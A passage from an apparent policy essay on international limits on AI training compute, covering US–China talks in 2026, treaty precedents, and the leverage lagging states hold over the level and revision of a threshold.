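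The United States and China could agree on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP without anyone else, since they have most of the world's AI compute and nearly all the developers such a rule would bind. But their talks on AI guardrails in May 2026 ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of these announcements included a limit on training compute.

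In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not bind other states. A similar compute limit between two powers would leave India or Brazil legally free to train whatever models they could, and might even help them catch up. It would restrict them only if the two powers protected the limit by refusing to sell them chips.

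To influence where a threshold falls, lagging states would need support from countries in the chip supply chain. Taiwan produces most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest layers. Neither place has a frontier developer, yet each could do far more to obstruct a threshold than most members of the G77 could. Taiwan might still have no seat, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the agreement through separate arrangements, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which it is not a party. Taiwan depends on American protection, and the Dutch government has tightened its export controls under American pressure, so their considerable leverage is hard to use against Washington.

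Other plans would include a few more states. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO. That would put Iceland and Latvia among the founders and leave out India, Brazil and every African state.

### The number, its revision and the payment

A weaker state that can't change a proposed limit can sometimes win a concession for accepting it. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan wanted a battleship fleet 70% as large as the American or British one and had to accept 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their islands in the western Pacific. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

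The table sorts the evidence on each source of leverage by what it has changed.

| Source of leverage | The number | Who revises it | Access or payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to undo the limit | No compute case; the ozone limits for poor countries may be one | A joint veto in the ozone treaty | The ozone fund |
| General Assembly votes | None | Seats on a Panel that cannot set a threshold | Non-binding promises |
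| Legitimacy | None | Safeguards in older treaties | Wording on access to evaluators |
| Minerals | None | None | Investment for DR Congo; a suspended export rule for China |
| Electricity and sites | None | None | Chip deals for Gulf states |
| Large markets | The EU's 10^25 for models sold there | The European Commission | Contract terms, if buyers ask for them |
| Rival suppliers and forums | None | Votes in the Chinese-led organisation, which sets no threshold | Many offers, few delivered |

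Lagging states have won the most on access, and the gains have gone mainly to those with energy, capital or minerals. They probably give too little attention to the rule for revising the threshold, which can matter more than the starting number to a state still years from reaching it. Leading states may also concede a vote on future changes more readily than a different starting number, because the vote has no immediate effect on them.

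Finke recommends that an agreement run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. Lagging states could ask for seats in that organisation in return for signing, but they might not always vote to raise the limit. When a cap rises from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, companies that already own 37,000 chips can use the higher limit within months, while a state with 500 chips would need years. A government that objects to a low cap today could therefore have good reason to oppose raising it quickly, unless it would also receive the chips needed to use the higher limit.
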